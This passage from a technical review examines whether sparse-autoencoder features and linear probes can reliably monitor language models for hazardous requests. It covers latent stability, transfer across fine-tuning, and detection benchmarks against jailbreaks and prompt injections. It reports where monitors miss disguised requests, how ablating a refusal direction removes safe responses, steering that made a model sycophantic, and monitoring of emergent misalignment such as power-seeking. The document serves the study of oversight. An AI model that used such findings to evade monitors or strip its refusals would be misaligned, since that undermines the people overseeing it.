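$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

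Each direction is a weighted average of the archetypes, so it lies inside the region they enclose. A relaxed version lets each direction move up to a limited distance $\delta$ from that average. Fel and colleagues reported that the dictionaries were much more stable, and that the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as the best existing SAEs.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung dispute the explanation for this stability. In the released code, each direction starts out equal to one archetype, and every run uses the same archetypes. Two runs therefore begin training with identical dictionaries, although their encoder weights and the order of their data differ. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points move towards each other.

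They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions and dropped the archetypal constraint. The distances below are 1 minus the mean cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower means more agreement:

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia 160M | Variance explained, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
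| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

SAEs that shared an initialization agreed more without the archetypal constraint than with it. The constraint also made reconstruction worse, and much worse on Pythia. Another test on Pythia used archetypal SAEs with different random initializations. The distance between runs, measured here from each latent to its nearest neighbour, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs reached a lower distance of 0.17.

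Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the measurement. Activations often share a large common offset, so cluster averages all point in roughly the same direction from the origin, and any two look similar. On Pythia, the average similarity between *different* archetypes was 0.36, and it dropped to almost zero once they subtracted the mean activation. The archetypal paper describes a step that would have removed the offset, but the public code omits it.

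These tests are strong evidence against the constraint, but only in narrow settings. The image test used pictures of rabbits from a demonstration notebook, the language test used one layer of one small model, and neither varied the hyperparameters. Fel and colleagues also wanted dictionaries that stay stable when the training data changes slightly, and these tests did not vary the data. However, Gerasimov and colleagues also couldn't get competitive reconstruction with archetypal SAEs on text.

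A shared start is still useful in practice. A developer who retrains an SAE from the old dictionary can probably keep most of the old labels, and the table suggests that little accuracy is lost. But the match between the old and new latents isn't evidence that they belong to the network.

Archetypes also seem poorly suited to rare concepts. The 50-million-token Pythia test computed 4,096 cluster averages from 500,000 tokens. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would probably be missing from that sample, and if it did appear once or twice, it would barely affect the average of a larger cluster. If the concept's direction lay outside the region enclosed by the archetypes, the strict version of the method could not represent it.

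### Combining several runs

A team can also train several SAEs and combine them, rather than making each run agree with the others. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) proposed two ways to do this. Bagging uses independently trained SAEs side by side, while boosting trains each new SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. The simplest form of bagging keeps every latent from every run, so ten SAEs with 16,384 latents each would give 163,840 latents to label. Training and running them would take about ten times as much compute as one SAE.

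Bagging is useful for rare hazards because it improves coverage. Suppose a latent representing pathogen enhancement appears in only 20 percent of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten contains it is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent. But Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that adding runs would not produce a final list of features.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from several GPT-2 SAEs to improve stability. They collected the decoder directions and dropped any with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then counted how many runs contained a match for each remaining direction and used the 16,384 most frequent to initialize a new SAE. They trained this SAE briefly, on about two million tokens. Even with a modest number of source SAEs, most latents in the resulting dictionary were stable, and it explained nearly the same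 variance as a standard SAE.

The measured side effects were small. Automatic labels scored higher (0.850 against 0.818), and single latents were slightly better at picking out known concepts (0.673 against 0.656). The new SAE did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing a few latents affects only the intended concept. The main drawback is having to train the source SAEs. The brief final training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions help reconstruction.

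This method is more likely than a shared start to find something real, because it selects latents that recur across independent runs, and stable latents matter more to GPT-2's predictions on average. However, the pooled dictionary would tend to leave out latents for rare hazards, such as the pathogen latent that appears in 20 percent of runs. A developer could keep such latents on a separate list, validate them on labelled hazardous text, and use the stable dictionary for everything else.

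### Changing the network

All of these methods take the network as given. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, adapted the network to the SAE. They worked in two steps on Gemma 2 2B. First they fine-tuned an existing SAE with 65,536 latents, adding a penalty on overlap between decoder directions:

$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

Then they froze the decoder, inserted the SAE halfway through the network and fine-tuned the rest around it. Both steps used mathematics problems.

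The team tested whether the latents had become easier to manipulate separately by swapping the latent for one male first name with the latent for another while the model solved word problems. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9 percent of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2 percent with no penalty. Two other measures of side effects improved slightly at the strictest setting but got worse at milder ones.

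Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between penalty levels. But the model without the penalty also had an SAE inserted and went through the same fine-tuning. The comparison therefore measures how near-perpendicular directions affect accuracy, but not the effect of forcing the network's activity through 20 latents per token. It also provides little evidence about abilities other than mathematics, which a developer would have to check before deploying the altered model.

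This design has a large advantage for monitoring because the later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction. Whatever they use has to pass through the latents, where a monitor can read it.

Miller and colleagues did not test whether different seeds lead to the same latents. The latents they report keep the same position in the dictionary at every penalty level, but all the versions started from the same pretrained SAE, so the match may again come from a shared start. They describe low overlap between directions as a possible route to identifiability, and the classical guarantee of unique readings is closer to reach here than it was for GPT-2. With 20 active latents, the guarantee needs a coherence (the overlap of the most similar pair of directions) below about 0.026, and the theoretical minimum for a dictionary of this size is about 0.020. However, the penalty mainly reduces the average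 overlap, not the overlap of the most similar pair. Nothing in this training would preserve latents for rare hazards such as nerve agents either, because they hardly ever come up in mathematics exercises.

### Monitoring a subspace

A developer could also accept that individual latents vary and monitor the region they share. Suppose the developer trains several SAEs on one network and collects the decoder directions of all latents that respond to a set of hazardous texts. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the few perpendicular directions that best cover this collection. With these $r$ directions as the columns of $V$, the score for an activation $x$ is

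$$s(x) = \lVert V^{\top} (x - \bar{x}) \rVert$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The score is the length of the shadow that the activation casts on the subspace. Another run might describe the same subspace with rotated directions, $VR$, but rotation doesn't change lengths, so the score stays the same. Two SAEs that divide a plane into different sets of three directions would give identical scores even if none of their latents matched.

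However, the score discards direction within the subspace. For example, if one axis of a plane stands for growing a vaccine strain and the other for making a strain more dangerous, activations at $(5, 0)$, $(0, 5)$ and the mixture $(3, 4)$ all score 5. No threshold on the score can separate the vaccine maker from the attacker. The developer could train a small classifier on the coordinates $V^{\top}(x - \bar{x})$ to tell them apart, but that classifier is just a probe restricted to a few dimensions.

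A useful monitor would also need a small subspace for each hazard. On average, a random direction in $n$ dimensions has a fraction $r/n$ of its squared length in an $r$-dimensional subspace. That fraction is 0.7 percent for five of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, but around 60 percent for the whole region occupied by unstable latents, which has an effective dimension of 450 to 500. A score for that region would therefore be high on almost any text. The large region recurs across seeds, but a small subspace for one subject might not.

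The idea worked under good conditions in an experiment with artificial data by Gerasimov and colleagues. They built 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them unrestricted and 20 confined to a single plane. The unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run. The confined ones reappeared only about 25 percent of the time, although the plane itself recurred well above chance.

The team recovered some of the confined features by taking activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracting the other latents' contributions, and clustering what remained. But this required knowing how many confined features there were, which nobody knows for a language model. Building the recovered directions into the SAE also didn't improve its reconstruction.

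Gerasimov and colleagues did not turn these subspaces into a monitor or test them on hazardous text. A first test could reuse their method on an open model. Researchers would train ten SAEs with different random seeds, build a single-latent monitor and a subspace monitor from each, and set every monitor to the same false alarm rate. The loss of detail would be worth accepting if the subspace monitors' hit rates on new hazardous requests varied less across seeds than those of the single-latent monitors and were no lower on average.

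## Do features keep their meaning when the network changes?

Many common features keep their meaning when the network changes, but there is little evidence about whether rare ones do. Separately trained networks often have latents that respond to the same text, and an SAE trained on a pretrained network can usually reconstruct the activations of its fine-tuned version almost as well. But fine-tuning can change which latents respond to a request and how strongly, so a developer has to validate a monitor again on each new model, even if the old directions still work.

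### Why directions cannot be compared directly

Activations in two networks may have different lengths. Pythia 70M's have 512 numbers and Pythia 160M's have 768, so the cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Equal lengths don't solve the problem, because the axes are largely arbitrary. Suppose someone applies a rotation $Q$ to every activation in a network's residual stream and adjusts all the weights that read from the stream or write to it. Apart from details of how the layers normalise the stream, the network still produces the same outputs. A latent whose encoder direction $e$ has turned in the same way also gives the same reading:

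$$(Qe) \cdot (Qx) = e \cdot x$$

Rotating the activation space by a quarter turn moves a direction for "virus" from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The similarity between the old and new directions is 0, although the network behaves exactly as before. Two pretraining runs with different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same orientation. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so the old directions usually keep their meaning.

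For separately trained networks, researchers instead compare when latents are active. They run the same text through both networks and correlate the readings $a_t$ and $b_t$ of two latents across tokens:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar b)^2}}$$

If one latent has activations of 0, 2, 4 and 0 on four tokens and the other has 0, 1, 2 and 0, their correlation is 1. The two latents could share a label, but an alarm threshold of 3 on the first corresponds to 1.5 on the second.

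### Shared features in separately trained networks

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired latents across models by this correlation, then tested whether the paired latents were arranged similarly in both models. Its main measure, SVCCA, finds linear combinations of coordinates in each space that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, then averages those correlations. Rotating either space doesn't change the score.

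For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, based on the distances between latents within each model, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. Scores also varied by subject. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. In two Gemma models, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, against 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant.

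These scores cover only the pairs that passed the team's filters, typically about 20 percent. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no shared keyword among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents matched the same one. The scores are good evidence that the models share a core of similarly arranged latents, but they don't show that most latents belong to it. The Gemma comparison also used only 22,500 tokens, so it would probably miss a latent that is active once in a million tokens.

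### Crosscoders and apparently new features

Universal SAEs and crosscoders learn one dictionary from several models, so researchers don't have to match latents between separately trained SAEs. A crosscoder for a base model and its chat version computes a single reading $f_j$ per latent from both models' activations, but gives each model its own decoder direction:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = c^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = c^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

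If a concept exists only in the chat model, the base model has no use for that latent, and the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should fall to zero. Researchers score this with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

A score near 0.5 means both models use the latent, and a score near 1 marks it as "chat-only". A developer could search the chat-only latents for dangerous capabilities the model gained in fine-tuning.

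However, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many chat-only latents were artifacts of the L1 penalty, which for a crosscoder is

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

Suppose the chat model represents a concept at strength 1, the base model represents it at strength 0.2, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. With a single latent, the loss is lowest when each model's contribution shrinks by $\lambda/2 = 0.25$, or to zero if it is smaller than that. The chat contribution falls to 0.75 and the base contribution falls to zero. The latent looks chat-only, although the base model represents the concept weakly. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

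In the other artifact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different latents for the two models. For example, it can use two latents with the same readings, one for each model, at exactly the same penalty as one shared latent. The researchers found such duplicates with a cosine similarity of 1. Either artifact could lead a developer to mistake a hazard already in the base model for a new one.

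To check for these errors, they look for the multiple of a latent's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 suggests the concept is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 suggests it is equally present in both models. Calculating the ratio separately for the reconstructed and missing parts of the activation shows which artifact is responsible.

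The proposed fix is to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which removes the direct penalty on decoder length. It also makes duplicate latents wasteful, because only a limited number of latents can be active. On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed.

The team also tested the latents' causal effect by adding their chat contributions to base activations and passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by $\Delta_j$. Adding the top half reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50 percent near the start of a reply, compared with 6 percent for the bottom half. Over full replies, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as all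 its latents together. Searching only the latents could therefore miss much of what changed.

BatchTopK also doesn't separate new concepts from old ones that have become active in new situations. Suppose both models have a direction for dangerous requests, but only the chat model activates it on questions about poisons. Each crosscoder latent has a single activation that both models share, so the crosscoder needs an extra chat-only latent for those questions, even though both models already have the direction.

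### Comparing models with different designs

Crosscoders can also compare models from different developers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B using 100 million aligned pairs of activations. They had to align the text because the models split it into different tokens. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents because these can improve the reconstruction of both models. The researchers therefore reserved part of the dictionary for latents exclusive to each model.

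The reserved latents included one for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Turning the Qwen latent up or down changed the model's answers as expected, as did turning the Llama latent up, but turning the Llama latent down produced no interpretable behaviour. An ordinary crosscoder found only a single, broad version of the Qwen latent. On artificial data, the reserved design recovered more of the concepts that were exclusive to one model, but it usually produced more false positives too. That trade-off is reasonable for a first search, as long as someone checks the candidates.

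To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They steered the first model with a latent's direction and the second with the mapped direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. If the effects differ, the second model may lack the concept, or the map may represent it badly. A bad mapping is more likely for rare concepts, because the map is fitted to minimise average error, which rare concepts hardly affect.

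They also transferred a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from Llama to Qwen. They found the shared latents most similar to the Llama direction and combined the corresponding Qwen directions. Steering Qwen with the combined direction made it sycophantic in much the same way. A developer might try to transfer a hazard probe like this, but would still have to test whether it detects hazardous inputs, because a direction can influence a model's output without reliably identifying such inputs.

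### Using an old SAE on a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning largely preserves the directions that represent features, so a developer can apply the base model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the fine-tuned model. To test this, researchers replace the fine-tuned model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the increase was 0.863 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 for its chat version. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that SAEs trained on a base model worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version.

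In *Llama Scope* (2024), the increase was even smaller for the tuned model (0.090) than for the base model (0.162). The paper warns that this may only mean that the tuned model's tasks are less sensitive to errors. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream 7B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens, and found good transfer at every tested layer except the deepest.

Good reconstruction does not mean that the same latents remain active. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on six base models and their chat versions. Reconstruction was only about 7 to 9 percent worse on the chat models. They then selected the tokens whose base and chat activations had a similarity below 0.9, typically 13 to 17 percent of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, only 10 to 50 percent of the latents active in either model were active in both.

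Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features activate. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that any change in the readings of a fixed SAE reflects a real change in the network's representations. But an encoder that strictly limits the number of active latents can replace one latent with another after a small change in the activation. The low overlap could therefore exaggerate how much the network's concepts changed, especially on tokens selected because their activations differed.

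A case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B gives stronger evidence. The researchers ranked the SAE's latents by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only five of the top 64 were the same for the base and chat models. When they combined the chat model's top 64 latents into a direction and removed it from the chat model, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100 percent to about 10 percent. Removing a direction made from the base model's top 64 reduced the share only to about 70 percent.

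However, the base model had no chat format, so the prompts differed, and some of the difference in results may come from reading activations at different tokens. Even so, a developer who reuses an SAE should choose the hazard latents again using the new model and its real prompt format.

Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to detection quality. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error than SAEs trained on base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at identifying AI-generated text. The underlying models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows why a developer can't replace detection tests with a reconstruction score.

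### Following features through pretraining

During pretraining, latents can keep similar activity patterns while their directions change. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M and matched latents by correlation. They found 51 latents in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one that kept a similar pattern across at least four of the six checkpoints after training began. Most were present after the first 1 percent of training.

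The latents' decoder directions settled much later. When the researchers replaced the final directions in Pythia 160M with the early ones, prediction loss rose by 0.96, slightly more than when they removed the latents. A direction from an early checkpoint can therefore become useless even if its label still fits. But the researchers trained each SAE in the main experiment on only about 256,000 activations, so incomplete training may explain some of the apparent movement. About a third of the persistent latents were also weakly active before the network was trained, when its weights were random.

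The results provide little evidence about hazards. The study counted a latent as alive only if it was active on at least 0.5 percent of tokens, and few latents for specific hazards would meet that threshold. In Pythia 160M, removing the 32 persistent latents with reasonably clear labels barely affected prediction loss, while removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91. Many of those 19 responded to broken characters and word fragments.

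Another approach is to train one crosscoder on several checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how three models with about a billion parameters learned subject–verb agreement. Pythia 1B's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and four billion training tokens. To see when each latent became important, the team estimated how much removing it would affect the correct answer at each checkpoint. They then divided the size of its effect at one checkpoint by the total across checkpoints:

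$$R_{i,c} = \frac{\lvert E_{i,c} \rvert}{\sum_{c'} \lvert E_{i,c'} \rvert}$$

A latent for plural nouns describing people had scores of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at one, four and 286 billion tokens. Another, for "man" as a word or word fragment, scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, as though it had nearly disappeared and then returned. The network may have used the concept differently at the middle checkpoint, or the crosscoder may have represented it with another latent. The crosscoder's L1 penalty could also have caused complete shrinkage, which removes a latent's decoder direction at one checkpoint. Deleting the latent there then has no effect, so $R$ is zero even if the concept is present.

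An SAE trained on the final checkpoint does not work reliably on earlier ones. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE trained on Pythia 160M's final output weights failed on early versions of those weights. Separate SAEs reconstructed the weights at each checkpoint, but their latents did not match across checkpoints. A shared dictionary can keep the latents matched, but it is more complicated and can introduce artifacts.

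### Could a feature give early warning?

For early warning, a feature would have to change before a dangerous ability appears in tests. Bayazit and colleagues don't show that this happens, because they chose which checkpoints to study after seeing where accuracy and activations changed. Stecher and colleagues used a classifier to predict which latents would persist, based on activity after 1 percent of training. It scored a latent that would persist above another latent 80 to 83 percent of the time, but only four of its 37 highest-ranked candidates in Pythia 160M were correct. The classifier also did not predict what the model would be able to do.

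The most direct test of timing concerns behaviour. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. The researchers used contrasting prompts to find seven trait directions, including honesty and power-seeking, and their monitor measured changes along them. A small classifier then used these changes to predict how often the model would behave harmfully.

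On new training datasets, the best version of the monitor missed 1.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 2.0 percent of safe ones. The best version based on SAE latents missed 31.8 percent and falsely flagged 19.9 percent. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, the main monitor raised its first alarm before behavioural test scores crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so the monitor gave some early signal, but the median lead time was zero. It could still save money by showing developers when to run expensive tests.

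Dangerous capabilities may be harder to monitor. A latent for pathogens could appear as soon as the model learns to predict news reports about outbreaks, long before it can help in a laboratory. The model could also gain a dangerous ability by combining existing concepts, without any new latent appearing. A useful warning feature would have to change between the time the model can predict such reports and the time it can help in a laboratory, and do so consistently across several networks. None of these studies tested a feature for hazardous knowledge in this way.

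### What a monitor can carry over

A developer can reuse more after fine-tuning than after training a new network from scratch:

| Part of the monitor | Fine-tuned version of the same network | Separately trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Try the old SAE or probe first | Find a match on shared text, or translate the direction |
| Label | Keep provisionally, then check new activations | Transfer only if both latents respond to the same hazardous and harmless cases |
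| Threshold | Set again | Set again |
| Validation | Reuse the test prompts, but measure all rates again | Reuse the test prompts, but measure all rates again |

Even small changes in scale can make an old threshold unsuitable. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base model. If fine-tuning raised every score from the pathogen monitor in the invented example by 20 percent, a harmless conversation that had scored 5.2 would score about 6.2, above the old threshold of 6.0.

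Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, then tested it on models whose weights had all changed. The scores still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones more than 90 percent of the time, but at the threshold set during calibration, the monitor missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints. For a larger Qwen model, a classifier calibrated on other models missed every dangerous checkpoint. After retraining on labelled data from the larger model, it missed 16.4 percent.

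If the monitor also reads the model's replies, the developer has to generate new replies to the same prompts rather than reuse old transcripts, because the new model may answer differently and activate different latents.

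## Do features detect hazardous requests better than simpler classifiers?

Features usually don't detect hazardous requests better than simpler classifiers if the developer has labelled examples of the hazard. A probe trained on raw activations then tends to do at least as well as a classifier built on SAE latents, and to generalize better to unfamiliar data. Some studies have found that latents do better, but mostly in comparison with probes that read only the last token of a prompt. The misuse detectors that Google and Anthropic have described use probes on raw activations, with a language model to check suspicious cases. Features are more useful when the developer doesn't yet know what to look for.

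### Why a probe needs no unique decomposition

Many dictionaries may reconstruct an activation $x$ equally well, but a linear probe doesn't use a dictionary. Labelled examples alone determine its weights $w$, usually through logistic regression. With a penalty on the squared size of the weights, logistic regression has a single best solution, so retraining on the same examples gives the same probe from any starting point.

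More complex probes depend on the random seed, but the developer can test the probe from each seed and keep the best, even if the probes disagree with one another. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained each of their designs with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data. Choosing that seed over a typical one lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the simplest design to the best lowered it by 3.9 points.

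A classifier built on latents also starts with less information. The probe's score splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

Weighting each latent by $w \cdot d_i$ gives the first part, apart from a constant. The second part is what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose a hazardous prompt produces the activation $(3, 2)$, a harmless one produces $(3, 0)$, and the SAE reconstructs both as $(3, 0)$. A probe on the second number separates the two activations perfectly, but their reconstructions are identical.

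Researchers nevertheless had a reason to expect latents to perform better. A probe with thousands of free weights can learn accidental patterns in its training data. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents might not learn those patterns, and so might classify new data more accurately.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this idea on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also wrote harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it.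 The shifted test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless variations.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 (a perfect ranking) on familiar data and 0.999 after the shift. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training data. A classifier on about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar data but clearly worse after the shift, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

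The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions. Their AUROC was lower than that of probes on raw activations, by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 after the shift. The SAE had discarded information that the probes needed mainly after the prompts changed.

Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the SAE did not beat the probe. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may lack some of the directions it needs. Latents for accidental patterns may also be as clean as latents for the real signal, in which case using only a few latents would not especially protect a classifier from relying on accidental patterns. The probe was nearly perfect, so the SAE had little room to do better. But this result, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

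Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a much broader comparison, using 113 yes-or-no datasets on subjects from front-page headlines to basketball players. For each dataset, they tried five standard methods on Gemma 2 9B's last-token activations and picked the one with the best validation score, then repeated the selection with SAE probes as an added option. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

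The SAE probes also didn't help on average when the team reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made positive examples as rare as 5 percent, or corrupted up to half the training labels. In the test with corrupted labels, the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On eight datasets with altered test inputs, the SAE probes often generalised worse.

In one of these datasets, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the team translated the sentences into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A hazard monitor built on such a latent could do very well in English tests and miss the same request in another language.

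### Why some studies favour latents

Much of the disagreement comes from how a detector combines information across tokens. Suppose a latent for pathogens has activations of 0, 5 and 0 on a three-token prompt. A detector that uses only the last token gets 0, while one that takes the maximum gets 5. Taking the maximum makes sense for a latent, because a high value means roughly that the concept occurred somewhere in the prompt. It makes much less sense for a raw neuron, whose axis has no special meaning.

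Raw activations need a different method. An attention probe learns one set of weights, $q$, for deciding which tokens matter and another, $v$, for scoring them:

$$s = \sum_t a_t \, (v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}$$

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2 percent of datasets. SAE probes that took the maximum over all tokens won on 19.6 percent against methods that still read one token, but on 8.7 percent when the comparison included attention probes. The researchers suggest that a weak baseline may also explain why an earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for latents in detecting biology-related misuse.

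The most favourable result comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested three Gemma 2 models on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's activations over the text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and fitted a logistic regression to the full set of latents. The classifiers reached a macro F1 above 0.8 and often beat both a last-token probe and a word-count classifier. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, and macro F1 averages it over the classes.

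This is consistent with the negative results because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, the latents had access to every token and the competing probe had access to only one. The main tests also used held-out parts of the datasets used for training. When Gallifant and colleagues trained on English toxicity data and tested on other languages, performance was moderately lower than when they trained on each language directly.

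In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) ran similar comparisons at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, to detect false answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They also tried "prompted probing", in which they followed the passage with a question, such as whether it contained violence, and applied a probe to the last token of the question.

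Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of data, SAE probes that took the maximum over tokens did about as well as prompted probing, and both generally beat an ordinary last-token probe. Film reviews were an exception, because taking the maximum over tokens seemed mainly to add noise there. Asking the model directly was a good baseline when labels were scarce, but all the probes were much better at detecting false answers.

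The methods ranked differently when the test data differed from the training data. For both harassment and violence, the researchers trained detectors on English passages and tested them on other languages, then trained detectors on conversations and tested them on other text. In two of these four cases, SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary last-token probes with the same score on familiar data. Prompted probes did as well or better in all four. OpenAI advises using SAE probes when running extra prompts is too expensive, but that advice may not hold because its comparison left out attention probes, which are a stronger competitor.

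### Detectors that read the text

All these detectors can exploit quirks of their training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Prompt injections are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could score well just by recognising a dataset's style. Fomin therefore trained detectors on all but one of the datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

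Raw-activation probes tend to outperform SAE-based classifiers, but there are exceptions. On Llama 3.1 8B, a raw probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but only 0.912 on unseen datasets, where the SAE classifier scored 0.838. At a fixed threshold, however, the SAE classifier was more accurate than the raw probe on nine of the 17 test sets (Fomin merged two of the 18). Its overall accuracy was lower mostly because of one large collection of prompt injections, where it was right 26 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the raw probe. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE classifier was more accurate, at 76 percent compared with 68 percent for the raw probe.

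Fomin also compared the Llama probe with two classifiers that read only text. The probe's figures again come from datasets it had not seen:

| | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Raw probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Indirect prompt injections caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| False alarms on harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

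LlamaGuard was far better than the probe at detecting openly harmful requests, which it was built to catch, but the probe was better at detecting disguised ones. A developer worried about both kinds of request has reason to use LlamaGuard and the probe together. Tillman and Mossing also report that, in their informal experience, a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best probes.

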